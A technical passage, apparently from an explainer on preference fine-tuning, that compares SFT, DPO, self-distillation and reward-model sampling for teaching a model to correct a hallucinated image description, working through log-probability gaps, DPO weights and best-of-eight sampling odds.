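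Suppose we run SFT first and it raises the correction to −30. It may also raise the original slightly, say to −18, as it did with the uncorrected drafts in Berger and colleagues' work. DPO then has to close a gap of 12. The correction overtakes the original at a margin of 1.2, where the weight is still 0.23.

The model can also restate the correction in its own words. With the correction in its prompt, it might write "There are no people in the room", which keeps both the fix and the model's preferred opening. If "no" is 50 times less likely than "also" after "There are", and the other words are about equally predictable, the gap in log-probability is only 3.9. The new answer becomes more likely than the original at a margin of 0.39, where the weight is 0.40. But because the two answers are now so similar, likelihood displacement is a greater risk, and an SFT term or APO-zero would be a sensible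 precaution. Self-distillation doesn't need a pair. After "There are", the teacher gives "no" a higher probability than the student does, and training reduces the difference at that point. The editor's version can't teach this change because it doesn't begin with "There are".

The trainer can fit a reward model to this pair and many others, then have the policy describe the photograph eight times. If one description leaves out the invented people and the reward model scores it highest, the new pair consists entirely of the model's own text, and a gap of 1 would close at a margin of 0.1. But if most of the corrections in the data remove people, the reward model may learn to favour any description that omits people, even when the photograph shows a crowded room. The policy must also produce a good description. If only one in 50 of its descriptions leaves out the invented people, a set of eight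 will include one 15% of the time. For photographs where none of the eight is good, the trainer would still need the editor's text or the model's restatement of it.
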